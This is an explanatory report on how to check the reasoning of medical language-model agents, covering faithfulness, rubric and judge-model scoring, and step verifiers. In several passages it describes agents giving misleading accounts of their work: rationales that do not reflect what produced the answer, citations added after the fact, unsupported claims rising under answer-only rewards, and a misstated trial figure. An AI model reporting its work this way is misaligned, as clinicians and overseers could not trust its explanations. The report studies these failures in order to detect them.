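# Checking the reasoning of language-model agents in medicine and biomedical research

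## What there is to verify in an agent's reasoning

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. On its own, it answers a medical question in one pass, using only what it learned in training. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can call tools, such as a record search, a calculator or analysis code. Medical agents search patient charts, propose diagnoses and treatments, and run statistical analyses on biomedical data. They also produce explanations of their reasoning, usually in fluent prose. Anyone who plans to act on an agent's output has to judge both the conclusion and the steps that led to it, and the explanation may not describe those steps accurately.

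### What happens in a run

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fair picture of the work. Its 100 test tasks are adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each task starts with a written instruction naming the patient, the date and the documents wanted. The agent has 14 tools. Some search an electronic health record for laboratory results, medicines, diagnoses and notes; others change the record by creating a prescription, a referral or an order for a scan. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The model never sees the whole chart at once, so it sends a request, reads the result and chooses the next request.

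The harness is the software that carries these requests and gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. The model and harness together make up the system, and a test score measures the system rather than the model alone. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 750 audit questions about real hospital records, makes the same distinction.

Harnesses normally keep a log. *EHR-MCP* (2025) evaluated models that retrieve clinical information through tools, and its log held the opening prompt, each tool call with its arguments and response, and the final output. A full trace also includes the step-by-step text that the model writes as it works, which is called the chain of thought. The reasons that the model states for its answer are called the rationale.

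Some parts of an agent's trace can be trusted more than others. The harness recorded the tool calls and their results, so if the trace shows a request for a creatinine value, the agent made that request. The model wrote the reasoning text, so a reviewer who reads "I checked kidney function" still has to compare that sentence with the recorded calls. An ordinary trace does not contain the computation inside the model that led from one step to the next.

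### One dose, five properties

In an invented case, a doctor asks an agent what dose of an antibiotic to give a 78-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg. The antibiotic leaves the body through the kidneys. The hospital's guideline dose is 1,000 mg twice a day, or half that if creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter, is below 50 mL a minute.

The agent opens the laboratory results and finds this morning's creatinine, 1.2 mg/dL. It applies the Cockcroft–Gault formula, a standard estimate of kidney function: (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for a woman. The result is 37. The allergy list has nothing relevant, but the medicine list includes a blood thinner whose effect this antibiotic strengthens. The agent recommends 500 mg twice a day with extra clotting tests, and gives its reasons.

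When an agent recommends a 500 mg dose for a patient, five separate things can be right or wrong. The answer is correct if 500 mg suits the patient. The steps are correct if each retrieval, calculation and inference is right in itself. Grounding means that the record, paper or data a claim cites supports it, for example that the chart contains a creatinine of 1.2 with today's date. Process adherence means that the agent made the required checks (kidneys, allergies, other medicines) and avoided prohibited shortcuts. Faithfulness means that the rationale accurately reports what led the agent to recommend 500 mg.

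In the run just described all five may hold. Small changes to it pull them apart.

| What the agent does instead | What still holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 500 mg from last year's discharge letter and never opens the laboratory results | Correct answer | Process adherence |
| Forgets the factor for women and gets a clearance of 43 | Correct answer, process adherence | Correct steps |
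| Quotes a creatinine of 0.8 from March, with its date, gets 55 and recommends the full dose | Grounding of the quoted value | Correct answer |
| Opens the medicine list, misreads it and reports no interacting drug | Process adherence | Correct steps, grounding |
| Copies last year's dose and states that it did so | Faithfulness | Process adherence |
| Makes and reports every check properly, but would have written 500 mg whatever the creatinine | Correct answer and steps, grounding, process adherence | Faithfulness |

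A real case similar to the misread medicine list appears in *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), which tests how well agents answer questions from records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. One agent correctly fetched 77 medication entries but looked for the drug's name in the wrong field, so it answered 0 when the true count was 1. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had looked up the medicines would have missed the error. The errors in *EHR-MCP* were of the same type. The model chose the expected tools and gave them suitable arguments, but misinterpreted some of the results.

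A false reason can do harm even when the recommendation is right. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends the correct heart drug but says it reduces events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who believes the larger figure may monitor the patient less closely or dismiss an alternative treatment.

The "answer" has to include what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Liu and colleagues compared the failures of two leading models and found that the most common fault in carrying out actions was writing the right action in the note but never creating the order. In the dosing case, the chart would show 500 mg, but the pharmacy would receive no order.

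Checking process adherence requires a written list of requirements. Chatrath and colleagues provide one for questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to establish a baseline creatinine, search every later value in the window rather than only the first, and find when the scan took place, which may differ from when a doctor ordered it. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the usual thresholds do not apply and the right response is abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer because the evidence does not settle the question. The dosing agent would face the same problem with a dialysis patient, since creatinine clearance no longer determines the dose. Any such list can penalise a sound approach that its writers did not foresee. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the reference claims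 they use to score their own agent.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard account of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language software in general. It distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, developers can train a second program on human-written explanations and attach it to a model. Its output will read well, but nothing ties it to how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

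Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with an expert's answer key does not measure faithfulness either, since a faithful account of bad reasoning will not match the key. Explanations can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which outputs to trust, even though the highlighting would misdescribe every decision.

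A pharmacist who finds an agent's dosing rationale persuasive has assessed its plausibility. If she also compared it with the chart, she has assessed its grounding. Neither check shows whether the creatinine value led the agent to recommend 500 mg. A perturbation test examines this more directly. It changes one part of the input or reasoning, here the creatinine to 0.6, and reruns the agent to see whether the dose changes. If the dose stays at 500 mg, the stated reason is doubtful. If it doubles, the creatinine affects the dose, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cautions that a changed output does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

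Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will diverge from that process on some inputs. Researchers can therefore nearly always find a counterexample, which would make nearly every explanation "unfaithful". It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. The dosing agent's reasons might track creatinine closely in middle-aged patients but hardly at all in very old patients, for whom it picks a low dose regardless. A single verdict would hide that difference. Jacovi and Goldberg left the measure of faithfulness for others to work out, so a hospital cannot yet use their argument to decide how faithful an explanation needs to be.

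Medical writers also distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) treat plausibility as important but dispensable in biomedicine. They consider faithfulness necessary because the decisions have serious consequences. Jiang and colleagues adopt the graded view and want separate experiments to test faithfulness, in addition to any scoring of the text. A checklist can verify what a rationale contains, but even a complete and correct rationale may not have caused the answer.

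Several medical papers use "faithful" for what this report calls grounding. Chen and colleagues call an explanation faithful when the evidence the agent retrieved entails every claim in it. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for reasoning steps that fit and properly weigh the retrieved evidence. *MedCEG* (2025) scores "Evidence Faithfulness" from 0 to 2, with full marks when every step traces back to information in the case. These measures are useful, but the last agent in the table could earn top marks on them even though it would have written 500 mg regardless. The reverse confusion can also occur. Chen and colleagues describe a model that answers from memory and fills in citations afterwards, but this is a claim about what caused the answer, which a count of unsupported citations cannot establish alone.

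### Why one right answer is weak evidence about the next

Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, distinguish a reasoning outcome, the conclusion reached, from reasoning behaviour, the logic that led to it. They find that most work on medical models examines the outcome, but different reasoning can lead to the same outcome. In an example from Rizzo and colleagues, a program can tell photographs of zebras from photographs of salmon by the animals' stripes and gills, or by the savanna and river in the background. The two methods agree on ordinary photographs but disagree when a zebra is standing in a river.

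The forgotten factor in the dosing formula works the same way. For the 78-year-old woman, leaving it out raises the estimate from 37 to 43, which is still under 50, so the dose is right. But any woman whose true clearance is between 42.5 and 50 will get an estimate above 50 and receive double the dose she should. This error can't be detected from the first correct answer. A long run of correct answers would be better evidence, but only if some of the test patients had clearances in that range.

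An agent may fail even a task it has already completed. The best agent that Liu and colleagues tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks in a single attempt and 28% in every one of three attempts. So roughly four in ten of its successes were on tasks that it also failed at least once.

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's reasoning worse. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model this way, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, but the share of claims with no citation, or with a citation that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chatrath and colleagues audited 16 existing systems and found cases in every one where a defective investigation led to a correct conclusion.

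### Acting on a patient and building on a claim

How much of an agent's reasoning someone needs to verify depends on how they use the agent. A clinician who relies on it for one patient needs that particular run to be sound before she acts on it. She can open the chart and redo a kidney-function calculation, for example, in a minute or two. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) outlines a treatment-planning agent that weighs kidney function, past medicines and interactions, and requires a clinician to approve any recommendation before it reaches the patient. This safeguard is only as good as the clinician's checking, and it adds little if she approves a recommendation because the rationale reads well.

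Suppose instead that an agent doing research analyses 40,000 hospital records to find out whether the halved dose cures fewer infections, and makes the same mistake with the formula. It puts every woman with a true clearance between 42.5 and 50 into the wrong group, and the error carries over into a single sentence about cure rates. Other scientists may design a trial based on that sentence without ever seeing the trace. But in research there is usually time to rerun the code or try the question on another hospital's data, and neither check depends on why the agent chose its analysis. Faithfulness matters most where nobody can easily work out the answer again by other means, as with a difficult diagnosis in which the clinician has little but the stated reasons to go on.

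Eight kinds of evidence bear on these properties, and each answers a different question:

- Expert scoring: do clinicians who read the written reasoning find it sound?
- Automated step checking: can a verifier, meaning a program or model that judges a trace or a step in it, find the step that went wrong?
- Audits of logged investigations: did the agent look where it had to look, and does the record support what it reported?
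- Perturbation experiments: does the answer change when the stated reason changes?
- Studies of model internals: what computation produced the answer, and does the chain of thought reflect it?
- Re-analysis of research claims: does a finding hold up when other people repeat the work or try it on new data?
- Trials with clinicians: do doctors who see an agent's reasoning catch its errors, or do they show automation bias, accepting output that they should have questioned?
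- Tests and monitoring of systems in use: does performance last once the system meets real patients and real records?

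## Expert scoring of written clinical reasoning

Medical schools graded written reasoning long before language models existed, because a student who names the right disease may have guessed. The same method works on an agent's rationale. An expert checks the rationale against a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains, and marks which items are present.

### Tools built for trainees

In 2015 Baker and colleagues published IDEA, a rubric for the notes that medical students write when they admit a patient to hospital. Graders score the student's summary of the case, the differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain it), the explanation, and the alternatives the student considered. Jiang and colleagues report grader agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between notes rather than from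 the graders. It was 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. Agreement at that level is high enough for giving students feedback but not for deciding whether they pass. A 2022 redesign, Revised-IDEA, reached 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90) on notes by doctors in training. Nobody has established how well graders agree when they use Revised-IDEA to score a model's output.

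The Script Concordance Test measures how new information changes a test-taker's clinical judgment. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns one new fact and marks, from −2 to +2, how much less or more likely it makes the diagnosis. If the suspected diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung, a swollen calf should get a positive mark and an irrelevant fact should get a 0. The score depends on how the marks compare with those of an expert panel.

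These tools work only if what someone writes reflects their thinking. A student who writes "I considered a clot, but the normal blood test made it unlikely" gets credit for weighing the test result, which she deserves only if she did weigh it. Another tool for trainees, the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, also gives credit for noticing one's own uncertainty, which makes sense only if the speaker is sincere. For students the assumption is imperfect but reasonable, since a supervisor can question them and watch them with the next patient. A language model learned from text in which many doctors explain their reasoning, so it can produce the sentence about the blood test whether or not the result affected its answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that a rubric applied to a model scores "expressed" reasoning.

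### Deciding too early

McCoy and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for models from the Script Concordance Test, using 750 items from ten international datasets. They compared ten models with medical students, doctors in training and senior physicians. Jiang and colleagues report that even models optimised for reasoning scored much lower than they had on multiple-choice exams. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, so they treated findings that the experts considered weak or irrelevant as decisive.

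Rao and colleagues found a related fault in an April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*. During 2025, they tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. The models received each case in stages, and medical students scored every stage against the MSD Manual, a standard reference work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis, as HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) notes, but much weaker at listing possible diagnoses. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* gives a failure rate above 80% for every model on that task. The models typically settled on one diagnosis while others were still possible, a fault called premature closure.

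The 80% figure makes the models look worse than they are, because a response failed unless it was fully correct. A list with five of six expected diseases counted the same as a list with none. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The weakness still matters for agents, because they usually have to choose what to look up before they have the whole case. The study's overall score takes account of such gaps, and ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Marc Succi, one of the researchers, explained in TechTarget that a plain average can hide a model's very poor performance in one area.

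Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, cite MINT, a benchmark that releases the evidence piece by piece. Models again tended to commit to a diagnosis too soon, and their accuracy could improve substantially when the question about the diagnosis came in a later turn.

### Omissions

A rubric needs a source of correct reasoning. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, took theirs from published case reports. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each report as a structured case and extracted the reference reasoning from its discussion section. Five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 worked through the cases, and a program built on GPT-4o split their rationales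 into steps and calculated three scores:

- Efficiency is the share of steps that add something, instead of repeating earlier steps or quoting the case.
- Factuality is the share of those useful steps that agree with medical sources the program finds on the web.
- Completeness is the share of the reference steps that appear anywhere in the rationale.

Suppose a model writes ten steps. Nine add something, so the model scores 90% for efficiency. All nine are true, so it scores 100% for factuality. The case report contains eight steps, and the model's text includes six of them, so it scores 75% for completeness.

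The real results were similar. When the models received every test result, DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 90% of cases correctly and the other four exceeded 83%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest factuality, 98%, but included only 83% of the reference steps. Qiu and colleagues put this measure of completeness between 70% and 80% overall. Models did worse when they had to request the tests themselves. DeepSeek-R1 requested 44% of the tests that the doctors had used, and its diagnostic accuracy fell to 72%. Models often requested results they already had when given more rounds.

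Completeness is the only one of the three scores that can detect an omission. Someone who verifies a rationale sentence by sentence checks only what the agent wrote, and so misses whatever it left out. Suppose the agent dosing an antibiotic never opens the patient's medicine list. It writes that the patient's creatinine clearance is 37 and that the guideline halves the dose below 50. Both statements are true, so factuality is 100%, but the agent doesn't mention that the patient takes a blood thinner whose effect the antibiotic strengthens. To find this omission, the checker needs a list of what the rationale should cover, drawn from the case rather than from the answer.

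For the second list, Qiu and colleagues treat every step in a case report as essential, but the report's author wrote it after the case was over and may have included points because they were interesting. Case reports also rarely explain why the doctors ordered a test, so the benchmark has no completeness score for choosing tests, the task models did badly at.

### Critical criteria that models miss

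*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) compares GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases, which practising clinicians wrote with an ideal answer for each. The ideal answers were broken into 184 yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical) because some omissions matter far more than others. The models answered in a single pass, without tools, and clinicians marked the responses.

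| Weight of criterion | Number of criteria | GPT 5.4 met | Claude Opus 4.7 met | Gemini 3.1 Pro met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 34% | 45% | 27% |
| 4 | 21 | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 42% | 32% |

All three models missed 55 of the 108 critical criteria. In one case, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload, but every model kept the admission diagnosis of heart failure. Another patient had asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The models ruled out labetalol, a standard treatment that can narrow the airways. The clinicians wanted them to call asthma a relative contraindication, check how severe it was, and weigh the risk against the benefit.

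Ismail and colleagues call their result an inversion of clinical priority, because the models met the trivial criteria and missed the critical ones. The table supports a weaker claim. There is no consistent trend between weights 3 and 5, so the contrast depends on the eleven easy criteria at the top of the table. Since the models also met nearly all the criteria for style and following instructions, it is safer to conclude that they present their answers well but miss much of the clinical content, whatever its weight. The absolute rates also overstate how often models fail in general, because the researchers kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%, and because 33 of the 55 shared misses came from the pregnancy case. Without that case, all three models missed 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%.

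Even so, these were recent models, and a doctor could easily overlook such gaps in a well-organised plan. Jiang and colleagues propose capping the total score of any response that omits a safety-critical point, however many other points it covers. They have not yet tested the idea.

### Good reasoning with wrong answers

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest direct comparison between expert scores and accuracy. Its benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 hard questions from ten public datasets. Two physicians independently wrote the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled disagreements. Experts then read the rationales of twelve models and recorded the share of necessary steps in each rationale.

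MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model, had the best reasoning score, 0.759, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the best accuracy, 69%, but a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues point to wrong answers with partly valid reasoning and right answers with flawed reasoning. They conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to reasoning quality.

The scoring rule may also have contributed. It counts the expert steps that appear in a rationale and subtracts nothing for false statements, so a model that writes at length has more chances to earn points. Results from ExpertLongBench, a general benchmark of long expert writing, give some reason to worry about this. Jiang and colleagues report that models covered over two-thirds of its checklist items on average, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. A reasoning score based on coverage therefore needs a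 separate score for errors.

### Model judges and agreement by chance

Because expert marking is slow, many researchers use a model as the judge, and some train verifiers for this task. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, expert marking took about 62 hours per evaluation, while GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, took 52 minutes and cost under a dollar.

A judge model needs the physicians' reasoning steps to score rationales much as experts do. Without them, GPT-4o-mini scored all twelve models between 0.82 and 0.91, and its scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.01 to 0.27). When it checked each expert step against the rationale, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. Scores still depended on which judge was used. Larger judges gave one model's rationales about 0.52 to 0.55, whereas three small Llama models gave the same rationales between 0.70 and 0.89. Judges also misread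 individual steps. In one case, GPT-4o-mini gave credit for a line of reasoning that the model being scored had considered and rejected.

Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It doesn't show whether a judge and an expert give the same verdict on the same step. Researchers often report the percentage of identical verdicts instead, but that can mislead when most steps pass. Suppose two raters mark the same 200 steps:

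| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 165 | 15 |
| First rater fails | 15 | 5 |

Each rater passes 180 steps, or 90%, and they agree on 170, or 85%. But two raters who passed 90% of steps at random would both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

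The raters agreed on 85% of steps, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Each rater failed 20 steps, but only 5 were the same, so they barely agree about which steps are wrong, which is what anyone checking an agent wants to know. If each had passed half the steps, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

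Reviewers confirmed 99% of MedR-Bench's factuality verdicts in a sample of 100 cases. But in most of its settings about 95% of steps were true, so a judge that marked every step true would also have been right about 95% of the time. Reviewers confirmed only 90% of the completeness verdicts, which reflect omissions.

Ismail and colleagues also had their three models grade the responses, and the models' verdicts matched the clinicians' on 93% to 95% of criteria. The researchers did not calculate kappa, but their counts allow an estimate. The clinicians passed 38% of criteria, so if the models passed a similar share, chance agreement was about 53% and kappa was about 0.85 to 0.88, which is strong agreement. The clinicians reconsidered any verdict that at least two of the three models disputed, which may have raised the agreement.

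### The audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on three general benchmarks with no clinical focus, collecting about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, which records which of two chatbot answers people preferred, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51.

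That gap is not a suitable standard correction for medical judges. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, and with that value their formula converts 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.78, not 0.51. Most likely, they left ties out of the agreement figure but kept them in kappa. On RewardBench, where the labels have only two values, the average gap was 10 points, close to what correcting for chance agreement would produce.

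Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers. A judge that does well on one kind of material may therefore do badly on another, so a hospital would need to test its judge on clinical cases. Repeating the test is not enough, because a judge can be consistently biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts every time (a reliability of 0.992), but it favoured answers for their position in the pair, and its verdicts were 19 points away from an even split. A judge that marks one rationale against a checklist avoids this position bias, but it can still repeat the same mistake every time.

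Checklists do make judges more consistent. Jiang and colleagues' CheckEval replaces ratings on a scale with yes-or-no questions, which raised average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45. This is again raw agreement, so part of the gain may be due to chance, and judges that agree can still share an error.

Experts are also an imperfect standard. Ismail and colleagues cite MedHELM, a large medical benchmark on which a panel of model judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, while the clinicians had only 0.43 with each other. A model judge can agree with clinicians as well as they agree with each other and still leave much doubt about any one rationale.

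### Written reasons and the cause of the answer

Even a perfect judge with a perfect rubric could score only the text a model writes. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning twice, first in a long passage of thinking and then in its formal answer. Qiu and colleagues scored both versions and used the formal one in their charts to make a fair comparison with the other models. A high score for either version would not show which of them, if either, led to the diagnosis.

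Expert scoring also can't show whether the models that reached correct answers with flawed reasoning in Zhou and colleagues' study had followed that reasoning or added it afterwards. Perturbation tests can be used to examine this.

The text matters to a doctor deciding about one patient, regardless of what produced it. If a treatment plan doesn't mention the patient's blood thinner, the doctor may miss a drug interaction even if the model accounted for it. Expert scoring can find that omission, provided the blood thinner is on the scoring checklist.

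## Automated checking of reasoning steps

The model judges that apply rubrics did best when physicians had already listed the steps to look for. Nobody writes such a list for each new patient, so a verifier checking an agent in daily use has to rely on the trace, its own medical knowledge and whatever it can look up.

Many verifiers are reward models, programs that turn a trace into a score. Developers use the score to pick the best of several traces or to train the model that writes them. An outcome reward model gives the whole trace one score, while a process reward model scores every step. Suppose the dosing agent forgets the factor for women. An outcome reward model might give the run 0.4, from which the pharmacist can see that something may be wrong. A process reward model might give 0.9 to the step that retrieves the creatinine and 0.1 to the calculation, so she can see which step to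 redo.

The distinction comes from research on mathematics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) traces it to a 2022 comparison of the two kinds of feedback. Later researchers paid people to label individual steps, then found ways to produce the labels automatically.

### Where step labels come from

A process reward model learns from reasoning steps labeled right or wrong. Doctors can supply the labels, but their time is expensive and they sometimes disagree. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians independently labeled the same 5,763 steps and agreed on 84.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.69.

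A cheaper method needs only an answer key. The developer takes a trace up to a given step, has a model finish it ten times, and scores the step by how many of the ten endings are correct. This method misses errors that don't change the answer in that particular case. Forgetting the factor didn't change the 78-year-old woman's dose, so nearly every ending will give the correct 500 mg and the faulty calculation will score high.

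*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) checks each step against passages retrieved from clinical guidelines and medical literature. If the search finds the right passage, a step's score depends on published knowledge as well as on the trace's final answer.

Researchers can also plant the errors themselves. Zheng and colleagues had language models damage correct chains of reasoning in specified ways, for example by inventing a test result or deleting a safety check. The researchers then know where each error is, but a planted error may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

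### Choosing among several traces

A verifier can improve answers without changing the generator, the model that writes the traces. The developer runs the generator several times on one question and uses the verifier to choose among the results. Suppose five runs on the antibiotic dose produce three traces that end in 1,000 mg (answer A) and two that end in 500 mg (answer B, the correct dose). The verifier estimates the probability that each trace is free of errors and passes those above 0.5.

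| Trace | Answer | Verifier's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | Pass |
| 2 | A | 0.30 | Fail |
| 3 | A | 0.20 | Fail |
| 4 | B | 0.90 | Pass |
| 5 | B | 0.70 | Pass |

A plain majority vote chooses A by three to two. If only the traces that passed can vote, B wins by two to one. B also wins, by 1.60 to 1.45, if each vote is weighted by the trace's score. But a developer who takes the trace with the highest score gets A, because the verifier scored trace 1 far too high.

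Voting can only choose an answer that the generator produced at least once. A verifier improves the vote as long as it passes traces with right answers more often than traces with wrong ones, even if it can't identify which step failed.

### Med-TIV, a verifier that looks things up

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier called Med-TIV. It receives a question, a finished reasoning trace and an instruction to analyse the reasoning step by step. When it needs a fact, it writes a search query, and a search program returns the three closest passages from a collection of about 24 million from PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks. It can search repeatedly before giving a verdict of 1 if the trace has no errors or 0 if it has any.

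One published run concerns a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer who has ringing in his ear and hearing loss a week after his first chemotherapy. The task is to identify how the responsible drug works. The generator attributed the symptoms to taxanes, which act on microtubules, part of the cell's internal scaffolding. Med-TIV first noted that doctors often treat this cancer with cisplatin, then searched for cisplatin's side effects and found hearing damage among them. It concluded that the correct option was the one describing cisplatin's action, cross-linking DNA, and gave the generator's trace a score of 0.

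The verdict was correct, but Med-TIV reached it by answering the question from scratch and comparing its answer with the generator's. The decisive fact, that this cancer is often treated with cisplatin, came from the model's memory before it ran any search. Its output also didn't identify the step where the generator went wrong.

The training did not demand any of this. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training program makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was

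reward = correctness × format

The correctness score is 1 if the verdict matches the label on the trace and 0 if it doesn't. The format score is 1 if the output follows the required layout, 0.25 if the layout is correct but a marker is repeated too often, and 0 otherwise. Neither score depends on the quality of the searches or the critique, so a verifier that rejects a bad trace for a mistaken reason can still earn the full reward.

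Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts on the same trace. If two of eight attempts give the right verdict, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that trace, so the training program discards it and draws a new one. Each of the two rounds used 20,000 traces, half of them correct.

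The traces came from Med-PRM's training data, which includes labels for single steps and for whole traces. Hang Zhang and colleagues left out the step labels because they wanted a method that does not need them.

The Med-TIV tests used multiple-choice questions. The MedQA questions come from the United States medical licensing exam. The generators produced up to 32 reasoning traces for each question.

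| Generator | One trace | Plain vote | Vote among traces Med-TIV passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

The main result is a 23.5% relative gain in accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model. This is a rise of 14.3 percentage points, of which plain voting accounts for 5.4. On MedXpertQA, a harder set of questions, the relative gain was 32.0%, but accuracy rose only from 12.2% to 16.0%.

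All three generators finish within a point of each other, although they started 12 points apart. The verifier probably limits how high they can score. Med-TIV is built on Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 70.9% on MedQA by itself, ten points more than Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a stronger model choose the answer, but not all of it can, because a version of the verifier built on Qwen2.5-7B still raised the Qwen2.5-7B generator's score to 72.4%.

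The searches made little difference. In a separate comparison, a verifier trained without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%.

With the same generator and collection of passages, Med-PRM reached 70.0% on MedQA. It was trained on 111,000 examples, retrieves its documents once before scoring, and returns numbers without a written justification. Med-TIV did better with four traces per question (72.1%) than Med-PRM did with 32, which is the basis for the claim that Med-TIV needs an eighth of the samples. That figure leaves out the verifier's own computation, and Med-TIV writes an analysis and may run several searches for every trace.

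Med-TIV, which was trained without step labels, chose better answers than Med-PRM, which scores every step. This shows that success at choosing exam answers is a poor measure of how well a verifier checks steps. It does not show that step labels are useless, because the two differ in too many other ways.

### Rewarding sound steps in training

Developers can also use a verifier to train the generator. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers, the share of its claims without proper support nearly doubled. Several groups have tried rewarding the reasoning steps as well.

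FaithMed, by Zhiyun Zhang and colleagues, trains an agent that can search for medical evidence before it answers. Clinicians helped write yes-or-no criteria for five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. A program cut the criteria from 26 to 15 by merging those that overlapped and removing those that almost all traces met or almost all failed. A medical expert then edited the remaining 15.

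During training, a judge model scores each step only on the criteria that apply to it. For example, a search request can earn credit for acquiring evidence, and a final answer for assessing the decision. The training program compares each step with similar steps in other attempts and adds a small part of the result to the reward for a correct answer. The researchers tested two small Qwen3 models on seven sets of exam and calculation questions.

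| Training | Qwen3 1.7B, average accuracy | Qwen3 4B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, but able to search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Plus criteria, credited to the whole run | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Plus criteria, credited to each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Crediting the whole run barely helped, because a good early search loses credit when a later step handles the evidence badly. Crediting each step added an average of 5.8 points compared with rewarding only correct answers. More than half of the 4B model's gain came from one set of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. When the researchers first trained both models on traces from DeepSeek-R1, the advantage shrank to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger.

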